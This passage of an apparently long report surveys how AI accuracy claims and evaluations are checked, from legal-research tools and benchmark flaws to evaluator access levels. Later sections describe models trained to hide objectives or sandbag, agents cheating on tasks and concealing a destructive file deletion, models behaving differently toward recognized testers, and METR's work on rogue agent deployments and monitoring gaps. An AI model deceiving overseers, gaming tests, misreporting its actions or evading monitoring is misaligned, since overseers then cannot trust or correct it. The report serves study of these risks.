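Other details, such as the attacks that got past Heron's filters and the best questions in its biological weapons test, are missing for good reason. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that full test transcripts would help evaluators verify results and spot bad methods, but might also reveal hazardous information. It suggests removing sensitive details that aren't central to the results, or restricting who can read the riskiest reports.

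McCaslin and colleagues propose a similar remedy. The company gives the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement about them in the system card. Under STREAM, the company then gets credit for the information missing from the card. This is sensible, but the reader now relies on that body's check instead of checking the result herself, which raises the usual questions about the body's independence.

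Companies may be tempted to describe an ordinary omission as a security measure. Elicitation methods are a hard case because the details might help attackers but can also be commercially valuable. For Heron's 57%, the company could publish the number of questions, the experts' average score, the number of runs and the date it fixed the threshold without helping anyone make a weapon. It would need to keep most of the questions secret, and somebody outside the company would have to read them to judge whether the 57% was meaningful.

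## How accuracy claims fare when outsiders test them

Outsiders can test most accuracy claims once a product is on sale. They often get a worse result than the company announced, but that doesn't prove the company's claim was false. The outsiders may have tested a different version, used different settings or chosen harder cases, and sometimes their own test is wrong.

### Legal research "without hallucinations"

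Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, and one New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing invented cases in a brief. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States, and both offered AI tools meant to prevent such errors. The tools search a database of real legal documents and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said the method cut hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero", but neither company published evidence for these claims.

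In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024; journal version 2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions. They preregistered the questions, recording them before the test so they couldn't later keep only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were ordinary research questions, 70 concerned law that varies between courts or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers entered each question by hand and checked the answers against the law.

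The three tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated most often, at nearly twice the rate of the other two. It answered 42% of the questions accurately, compared with 65% for LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4, a general-purpose model with no legal database to search.

Whether the companies' claims were false depends on what "hallucination" means. Magesh and colleagues counted any answer that contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis seems to have meant only that its links lead to real documents, and the Thomson Reuters executive also appears to have been referring only to invented cases. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI cited a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion. That citation was not a hallucination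 in LexisNexis's sense. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be perfect by the same standard. The claims may therefore have been true in a sense that would be useless to a lawyer.

The 17% to 33% range might be too high for a lawyer's routine work, because many of the questions probed known weak points. The results also don't apply to the second version of LexisNexis's tool, which the company released after the testing ended in April 2024. The researchers couldn't simply buy access to every tool. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for the Westlaw tool and provided it only after the researchers had published their first results.

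### Two scores for o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, published its own result on 18 April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that this result was lower than OpenAI's, and Dataconomy (2025) puts it at about 10%.

Both scores could be correct. OpenAI's December chart also had a lower bar, at about 7%, which was presumably the score with one attempt at each problem. OpenAI didn't explain how it got the 25% score. More attempts, more computing time, a different selection of problems or a different version of o3 could each have raised it. A customer who expected the released model to score 25% on ordinary attempts was misled, even if OpenAI measured the figure honestly.

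Epoch AI was not a complete outsider. OpenAI had sponsored FrontierMath, and the contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing this. Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many contributors didn't know about the sponsorship, and that it was slow to explain OpenAI's access to the problems and ownership of them. Epoch AI deserves criticism for that, but it later published a score far below the one OpenAI had announced.

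The argument about 25% or 10% is now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Settings can still change a score, but a test is not much use for comparing the best models once they get nearly everything right.

### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, supplies a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. When Wong and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021, they measured 0.63.

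The model also did poorly in some tests outside Michigan. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of this first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's figures may have been right for the hospitals where it measured them. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how quickly staff order tests, and researchers use different definitions of sepsis. The scoring method also affects the results. Many studies judge the model by each patient's highest prediction, which could give it credit for a warning that came too late to help.

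Epic then built a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems and gives AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. That is much better, but the study also found that results varied widely between institutions and that staff received a great many alerts, only a small share of which were right.

A model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. A model with an AUC of about 0.9 might catch 15 of them and also flag 12% of the other 980, or 118 people. Only about one alarm in nine would then be correct. The study advises each hospital to validate the model on its own patients, which is sensible because neither Epic nor an auditor working from Epic's data could do it for them.

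### The best of ten runs

A company can also overstate a model's accuracy by running a test several times and publishing only the best score, just as it could publish only the lowest of several biology scores.

Suppose Heron has a true accuracy of 60%, meaning it would get 60% right on an endless supply of similar questions. The company tests it on 500. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically differs from the true accuracy by chance, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. A single run is as likely to be too high as too low. But if the company does ten independent runs and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 63.4%.

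| Independent runs | Average overstatement if the company publishes only the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 4.1 points |

An overstatement of 3.4 points is easily enough to move a model ahead of a close rival.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, as they would be if each used a fresh set of 500 questions. Scores usually vary less when all ten runs use the same 500 questions. Suppose Heron always gets 250 of them right and 150 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 100. Its average accuracy is still 60%, but only its results on those 100 questions vary between runs. The standard error between runs falls to one point, and the best of ten overstates the average by about 1.5 points.

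*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) describes selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users to vote for the better of two answers. The site let a few favored companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the study period. In a simulation, a company that tested ten variants raised its best score by about 100 points. On a standard rating scale of this kind, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

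Some of that gain could come from choosing a variant that really was better, which is a good reason to test several. Singh and colleagues therefore also entered their own variants in the real Arena and found that multiple entries could bring an advantage even when the underlying models were identical. This can happen without any falsified votes, because the ranking method assumes a fair sample of results and the companies were withholding their worse ones.

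An auditor who compared Heron's 63.4% with the test logs would find it correct. She would learn about the other nine runs only if she asked and the company told her. An outside group wouldn't need to know about them, because it could run the test once on new questions and would, on average, get 60%.

### When the test is wrong

New results are only as reliable as the test that produces them. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of programming skill. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real software project. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the fault is gone. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers remove bad problems from an older collection, with three experts reviewing each problem.

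Many faulty problems remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the automatic tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem, for example, accepted only code with a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

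If all 82 tasks were impossible to solve from their descriptions, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, partly through memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The fixes were public, and every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce some of them, or exact wording from the problems, from memory. Flawed tasks therefore lowered the scores while memorization raised them, and these errors don't necessarily cancel out.

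OpenAI had a possible motive for criticizing a test on which its progress had slowed, but the evidence of memorization also cast doubt on its own model's scores. It recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after finding that roughly 30% of those tasks were also flawed, according to the news site The Decoder. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

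Expert graders can also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 research problems that physicists had supplied and whose answers were unpublished. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to have failed several. The experts then rechecked their own solutions, found subtle errors, and concluded that Astra's answers were right. Its final score was 49 out of 50, so an auditor who confirmed the original marking would have understated its accuracy.

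The score of 49 is imprecise because each agent attempted the full set only once under each condition. Even if the problems were independent, 49 out of 50 would be compatible with a long-run success rate from about 89% to almost 100%. But some problems were linked. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, made a sign error early in a linked series and carried it through the rest, which largely explains why it solved only 21 problems with web access but 26 without. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge these limits and have published the problems so that others can repeat the test.

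Faulty tests are not rare. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October. It verified one, found three flawed, and couldn't judge the other four because it had too little information about them.

### A tie on the index and a 17-point gap at work

Even sound tests can give a buyer the wrong idea of which model to choose. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level in November 2026. It also gave them and four other models tasks from its own work. Staff graded the results by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

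*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how an earlier round was graded. For each task, staff listed requirements like those they would apply to a colleague's work, and a model's score was the share it met. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that 65% of the work was usable, and the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back. In one task, the earlier GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A benchmark that checks only whether code runs could easily miss a mistake like that.

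This comparison is not enough to decide which model is better in general. The October round had only 11 tasks, all typical of one research institute, and Epoch AI had dropped a simple chart-making task because a model could usually do it. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. An overall score can hide such differences. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee shows that when GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index by two points, it was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

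### What an auditor who confirms scores would miss

Suppose a company hires an auditor to confirm that its model, Heron, answers 92% of a set of medical questions correctly. If she reruns the test and gets 92%, that rules out a made-up number. A rerun with fresh questions would probably also expose a lucky score. But a hospital still wouldn't know whether the answer key was right, whether Heron had memorized the questions, or how well it would do with that hospital's patients.

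An auditor could check much of this if her contract allowed it. She could ask for every run, write new questions, test the version on sale, and have doctors recheck a sample of answers. The sample should include answers the company marked right as well as wrong, because rechecking only those marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it. An auditor who did all this would be doing most of what an external evaluator does.

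The computing needn't cost much. Chandra and colleagues spent about $116 running GPT-6 Astra on all 50 physics problems with web access, though the experts' time was presumably worth far more. A hospital with 500 questions from its own wards, and doctors willing to mark the answers, could usually tell whether Heron's accuracy was 92% or 88%, but it would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

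## What internal teams can see and what outside evaluators can see

Heron's maker is much more likely than an outside group to find a failure that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations. If an outside group sampled 3,000 conversations, the chance that none would contain the failure is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 74%. The group would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The company has logs of five million conversations, which should already contain about 500 examples.

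A company's staff can have the faulty conversations in their records and still not find them. There are too many to read, so they need an automatic checker. If it searches five million conversations, catches 90% of the 500 faulty ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the staff will have to pick out 450 real cases from among about 50,000 false alarms. They also have to know what to look for. Once they do, perhaps because a pharmacist complained, they can count the cases, work out what they have in common and see whether a fix has worked. An outsider who finds one case usually has no access to the others.

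Logs are less useful before release because the public hasn't used the new version. Insiders rely instead on the weights, the training data, intermediate versions saved during training, and their colleagues. Suppose Heron gives the wrong dose when someone asks about a child's medicine in Portuguese. An engineer can search the training data for incorrect Portuguese leaflets, find the earliest saved version that makes the mistake, and ask the colleague who changed the data that week, whereas an outsider may never learn that the data changed.

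### What each level of access adds

Companies can share some of what their internal teams see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, published in January 2026, divides what a company can give an evaluator into access to the model, information about it, and time.

Its lowest level of model access, black-box, still gives an evaluator more than a customer gets. The evaluator might try Heron before release, question saved versions from earlier in training, read the reasoning Heron writes before it answers, switch the filters off, and use a version that doesn't refuse, since refusals could hide what Heron can do.

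Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and lets the evaluator retrain it on her own data. She might, for example, see the probability that Heron assigns to each possible answer. Suppose Heron gets a multiple-choice question right 30% of the time. If she sees only its answers, she has to ask about 84 times to estimate that rate with a standard error of five percentage points, but if she sees the probabilities, she can read it off after asking once. This helps less when Heron reasons at length first, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning it wrote that time. Retraining is a form of elicitation, and shows what Heron could do for someone willing to do a little more work.

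With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change everything inside the model. Its gradients show how a small change to the input would alter the output, so she can use them to search for an attack automatically instead of guessing. She can also look for signs that Heron contains information its answers don't reveal. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have tried this on a leading company's private model.

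Information from the company makes all of these tests easier to design and interpret. If Heron fails a chemistry test, its system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) may show that it was told not to answer. A list of topics that staff removed from the training data suggests where to look for gaps. The company's test results show what its staff have already tried, although an evaluator may get only a yes-or-no statement about them. For instance, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which is useful to know but impossible to check.

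Time also limits what outside evaluators can see. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That is long enough to run existing tests, but probably not to build new ones or repeat a test that broke. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A longer evaluation needs more help from the company, which might appoint one person to answer questions and sort out the evaluators' accounts. It also gives the company more time to change the model.

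The taxonomy combines these into three Access Levels:

| Level | Model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusals and control of the filters | System prompt, topics in and out of the training data, how the filters work, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update |
| AL2 | Adds retraining, answer probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds detailed methods for the internal tests | At least 20 business days | A large jump in ability |
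| AL3 | Adds full access to internal activity, gradients and the filters themselves | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | A release that depends on the result |

These access levels differ from the AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. An evaluator could have AL3 access, use it poorly, and reach conclusions that deserve little confidence.

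The outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell short of AL1 on the time requirement alone. The taxonomy concludes that companies could already offer AL2, and most of the technical tools exist, but AL2 would be a much bigger step up from those tests than it sounds. More of one kind of access can't always make up for less of another. For example, if Heron had a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular phrase, an extra month of black-box testing wouldn't help much unless someone thought of the phrase.

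### Does seeing inside the model help?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the general case for deeper access before the taxonomy was published, when voluntary outside audits of the leading private models were mostly black-box. It argued that a model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to understand it by trying some of them. A black-box tester also can't examine the parts of a system separately, so when Heron refuses a request, she may not know whether the model or a filter stopped it. And if the company knows what she will ask, it can correct Heron's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

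Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to code, documents, data and internal test results. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

White-box access lets an auditor run every black-box test and many others. She may still not find more in a three-week audit, because the extra methods may be slow or may not work. In 2025, researchers began to test directly whether the added access helps auditors find more.

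Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit quirks of the program that scored its answers in training, and also trained it not to admit this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send inputs and read outputs, did not find it.

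This is a striking result, but it comes from four teams and one model. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the game which the team needed more. The researchers couldn't repeat the game with the same people, because by then they knew the answer. Every team also knew there might be something to find. Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran another 2025 game on sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. Black-box access wasn't enough there either to identify the models that were sandbagging.

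In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got around the problem of repetition by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They planted one of 14 behaviors in each of 56 models. The behaviors included flattering users, quietly favoring Russia's interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. They trained the models in different ways, and trained them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and succeeded if any was right.

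| What the agent had | How often it found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus the best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| Chat plus a white-box tool meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tool had another AI model write many varied openings, outside the usual chat format, for the target model to continue. White-box tools helped with the easiest models, raising the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With models trained more strongly against confessing, they made the agent slightly less successful than it was with plain chat.

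Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had the right evidence but misused it. The honesty tool, for example, led models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. In other cases, a tool pointed to directly relevant features of programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

This doesn't really refute Casper and colleagues. A skilled human might have made much better use of the same white-box tools, and the agent never saw the training data, which the successful teams in the earlier game had. The best black-box tools also go beyond what a company's chat product offers the public. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that an evaluator with the weights will find any hidden objective. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points, and success averaged 22%. This ought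 to worry insiders as much as outsiders, because owning a model doesn't give a company a better way to find a hidden objective in it.

### What outsiders can have that the company lacks

Companies lack access to some evidence, most clearly classified information. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in 2024 and later helped the company build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. Anthropic's staff would have struggled to do this well alone, because much of what makes such questions dangerous is secret. For biological risks, a company's biologists can at least read published research on pathogens and hire people who have worked with them.

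An outsider can also give rival companies' models the same test, with a fair chance that the companies will accept the result. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), it has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

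InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. If Google had tested only its own models, it could have seen that Neon cheated much less often than Flash, but not that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated a tenth as often as Neon.

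Using one test for everyone matters because cheating rates depend heavily on the tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute ran five OpenAI and Anthropic models on a set of hacking tasks, 475 times each, and all five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of these runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on Gray Swan's test was 0.8%, but because the tests differ, the gap doesn't show that OpenAI had nearly solved the problem. The institute reports that when asked about what they had done, the models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, so an evaluator can't rely on models to confess.

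The people affected by a model's mistakes also have evidence. Outside researchers who tested Epic's sepsis alarm at the University of Michigan's hospital could compare its warnings with what happened to the patients. A company's logs record what Heron told a nurse, but rarely whether she followed the advice or whether the patient recovered.

Specialist skills are a weaker reason for external evaluation, because a company can hire specialists, though it can't hire all of them and may not know which ones it needs. In 2026, Anthropic let three research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design studies of how people use Claude. It picked them partly because they had expertise it lacked and partly because it already knew and trusted them.

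Anthropic concedes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that these groups pursued research it "would not have thought to design". The Stanford group, for example, asked what kinds of work people hand over to AI. Anthropic already had the conversations but had not asked that question about them. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep consequential tasks for themselves, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo. The group found that people delegated such tasks in more than half of the conversations.

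### Testers whom the model recognizes

A model may also behave slightly differently with insiders than with customers. One fault planted in AuditBench made a model give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Real models also treat some people in AI differently, although apparently nobody intended this.

*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, Transluce, August 2026) tested Claude with 280 user identities. Seventy belonged to well-known people in AI (many of them safety researchers), 70 to invented people with the same employers, 70 to celebrities, and 70 to invented members of the American public. Claude saw each user's email address and a short note giving their name and background, much as it might in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

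Each user then gave Claude the same four kinds of task, with about 100 examples of each. Claude had to:

- choose what to do in an ethical dilemma and say how confident it was that it would really do it
- estimate its chance of solving a very hard problem
- grade another answer out of 10
- respond to a request that might or might not be harmful

Who was asking should have made no difference to the first three, and arguably not to the fourth.

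Claude responded slightly differently to the well-known AI people than to the general public. Its confidence that it would follow through was 1.4 percentage points lower, its estimate of its chance of success on hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower. All three were also lower with the invented employees, but by less. Claude refused the well-known people's borderline requests about as often as anyone else's.

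Some individuals' names had much larger effects. The name of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, lowered Claude's confidence by 5 points and made it 7.3 points less likely to treat requests with suspicion. Claude was 14 points more suspicious of Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticizing claims about AI. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results are not evidence about the people themselves. They also tried Askell's name on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and in 16 the drop was statistically significant. An unknown person with an Anthropic address had a weaker and less consistent effect.

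An ordinary employee who tests Heron from a work account probably gets almost the same answers as a customer. The larger risk is that the model has information about the employee's job. When the notes said that invented staff at leading AI companies tested models for misbehavior, Claude's confidence fell by 3.8 points on average. If Heron is more hesitant with people who test it, its maker could overestimate how cautious it will be with everyone else. The company might also underestimate how suspicious Heron is of strangers, so the errors don't all favor the company.

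These results mostly measure what Claude said about itself, and nobody has shown that it cheats or hacks less when it recognizes a tester. But the effect would be hard to notice if it grew, because Claude's reasoning mentioned who the user was in only 0.84% of trials in a sample of the main experiment that focused on the users with the most extreme results.

Outside evaluators may have the same problem. Zhong and colleagues repeated most of the study on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and the second-largest overall effect came from an invented employee of Redwood Research, one of the groups that studied the attack on Hugging Face. With 280 users, one odd result may be chance. Even so, Heron might behave less naturally for a famous safety researcher at an outside evaluator than for an unknown pharmacist.

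### Barriers and questions nobody asked

A company can avoid most of that problem by testing from anonymous accounts. Other gaps in what it sees are much harder to close:

| What the company may lack | What stands in the way | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Classified knowledge of weapons | Secrecy laws | Let government experts test the model, and accept a verdict without full reasons |
| Results for rivals' unreleased models | The rivals' permission | Share an outside evaluator with them |
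| Results for rivals' released models | Perhaps their terms of use | Run its own tests, though rivals may not trust the results |
| Patients' outcomes | Privacy law and the hospital's consent | Pay for a study that the hospital runs |
| The questions real people ask | Very little | Ask them |
| Answers to an anonymous tester | Nothing much | Open an anonymous account |

The next-to-last row matters because some people want to know whether they are talking to a person or an AI. Earlier research on whether models answer this honestly relied almost entirely on questions that researchers or machines wrote, such as "Are you a robot?" UK AISI instead asked 784 people in 49 countries, in five languages, how they would find out, and collected 3,152 questions. Only 31% of people asked directly.

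The institute then put such questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models. The phrasing of the question and the topic of the conversation mattered more than which model was answering. UK AISI reasonably concludes that tests built on narrow or artificial questions can misjudge how models behave in practice. No law or secret prevented an AI company from doing this study first, and a company could do the next one. The study therefore shows that outsiders sometimes do useful work that insiders have left undone, but not that outsiders are irreplaceable.

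### Sharing access without giving away secrets

The usual way to protect a company's secrets is to let the evaluator work on a model without letting her copy it. She sends instructions to the company's servers, which run them on Heron's weights and return the results. Casper and colleagues call the most complete version of this "de facto white-box" access, because she can do everything except copy the model. The results can still reveal some secrets. For example, a skilled evaluator might work out details of Heron's size and design from enough answer probabilities, so the company may want to limit how many she can collect.

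Ordinary precautions also help. The taxonomy's suggestions include secure rooms, expiring accounts, confidentiality agreements and records of who opened which file. These measures take staff time, which may be a more serious obstacle than the risk of a leak for a company whose security experts are busy before a release.

Most of them protect only the company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators have secrets too. If an evaluator sends her questions to Heron through the company's servers, the company can record them and might train the next model on them. A government's questions about weapons could themselves be dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues call it a mutual privacy problem when each side needs to know something the other wants to hide. For instance, the evaluator needs to know exactly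 which version of Heron she is testing, while the company may want to see her questions before it accepts a bad score.

Having to send test questions to a model's developer has already limited outside evaluation. The organizers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, keep one group of questions completely secret, so they tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" group.

Secure chips, which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried on small systems, could protect both sides. Cryptography might also let a company prove that a particular model produced a particular score without revealing the model. Neither method was ready for routine use on the largest models at the start of 2026, partly because the calculations were too demanding. A simpler improvement would be to give every version of Heron a meaningless serial number, so that the evaluator and the hospital could check that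 they had used the same one. They would still have to trust the company to label its models honestly.

Usage logs need a different method, since the secrets in them belong to the users. Anthropic's pilot with the three research groups shows one way to do it:

1. The researchers write questions about conversations, such as what task the person is working on.
2. They try the questions on a public collection of chats, where they can read the originals and see whether the answers make sense.
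3. Claude answers the questions for about 250,000 private conversations and groups similar answers together.
4. The system drops any group with too few people or conversations in it.
5. Anthropic's staff review the remaining groups and pass them to the researchers, who never see a conversation.

The protection seems to have worked, since privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and couldn't. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also reports that staff removed or altered between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mostly because they described ways around the company's safeguards. In the Oxford study, staff also withheld all the answers to one question because they suspected that its wording had misled Claude. The researchers were free to publish conclusions that Anthropic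 disliked.

But the researchers had to take Claude's answers largely on trust, and Anthropic warns that those answers can be badly wrong. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will always name one. The public chats were also more casual than the private ones, so some questions that worked in the trial failed in the real study. The pilot left out business customers, so it would have shown nothing about a hospital that used Claude under a business contract.

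The fourth step also removes much of the insider's advantage in finding rare faults. A fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations would turn up about 25 times in 250,000, and the system might drop a group that small. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. A researcher who already suspected the fault could ask Claude a yes-or-no question about each conversation, but if Claude answered wrongly in even 1% of them, she would have about 2,500 wrong answers and only 25 real cases, and she couldn't read any of the conversations to check.

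## What evaluators with deep access found, and what they could publish

Until recently, hardly any outsider had enough access to show how useful deep access is. In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found only one company, Google DeepMind, that had recently let a specialist evaluator test a model before release. At that point, METR had apparently had no special access to unreleased models since the first half of 2023. In 2026, METR got much deeper access several times. It usually describes the terms of its access, so readers can compare what it saw with what it could publish.

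### Could AI agents go rogue inside the companies?

The broadest attempt produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which of its non-public facts could be published, and METR then wrote the public report.

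METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful things the agents are able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they would get past the company's safeguards). METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious countermeasures. It expected this to change substantially within months.

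That forecast looks accurate in hindsight. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July worked together in ways nobody had permitted, though they were not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI's staff had started them. No black-box tester could have made the forecast with much confidence, because it depended on unreleased models and on how well the companies monitored them.

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response. But a company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and could also leave the exercise silently. If Heron's maker had joined, read an alarming private report and withdrawn, the public report would have covered the other four companies without mentioning that a fifth had taken part.

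METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. That may be true, but METR writes in a footnote to the report itself that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solid nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore could not learn from the report which of the four companies was worst at monitoring its agents.

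The report also drew on an exercise in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. According to METR's *Updates*, outside reviewers with three weeks of deep access later found gaps in OpenAI's internal oversight of its agents.

### What Anthropic published and what METR read

Anthropic's risk reports allow a more direct comparison, because METR has read both the redacted and unredacted versions. For its first review, in October 2025, METR (2025) received drafts of both versions and asked for more evidence. Anthropic revised its report as a result.

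The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR saw five passages withheld from the public and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR judged that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in places.

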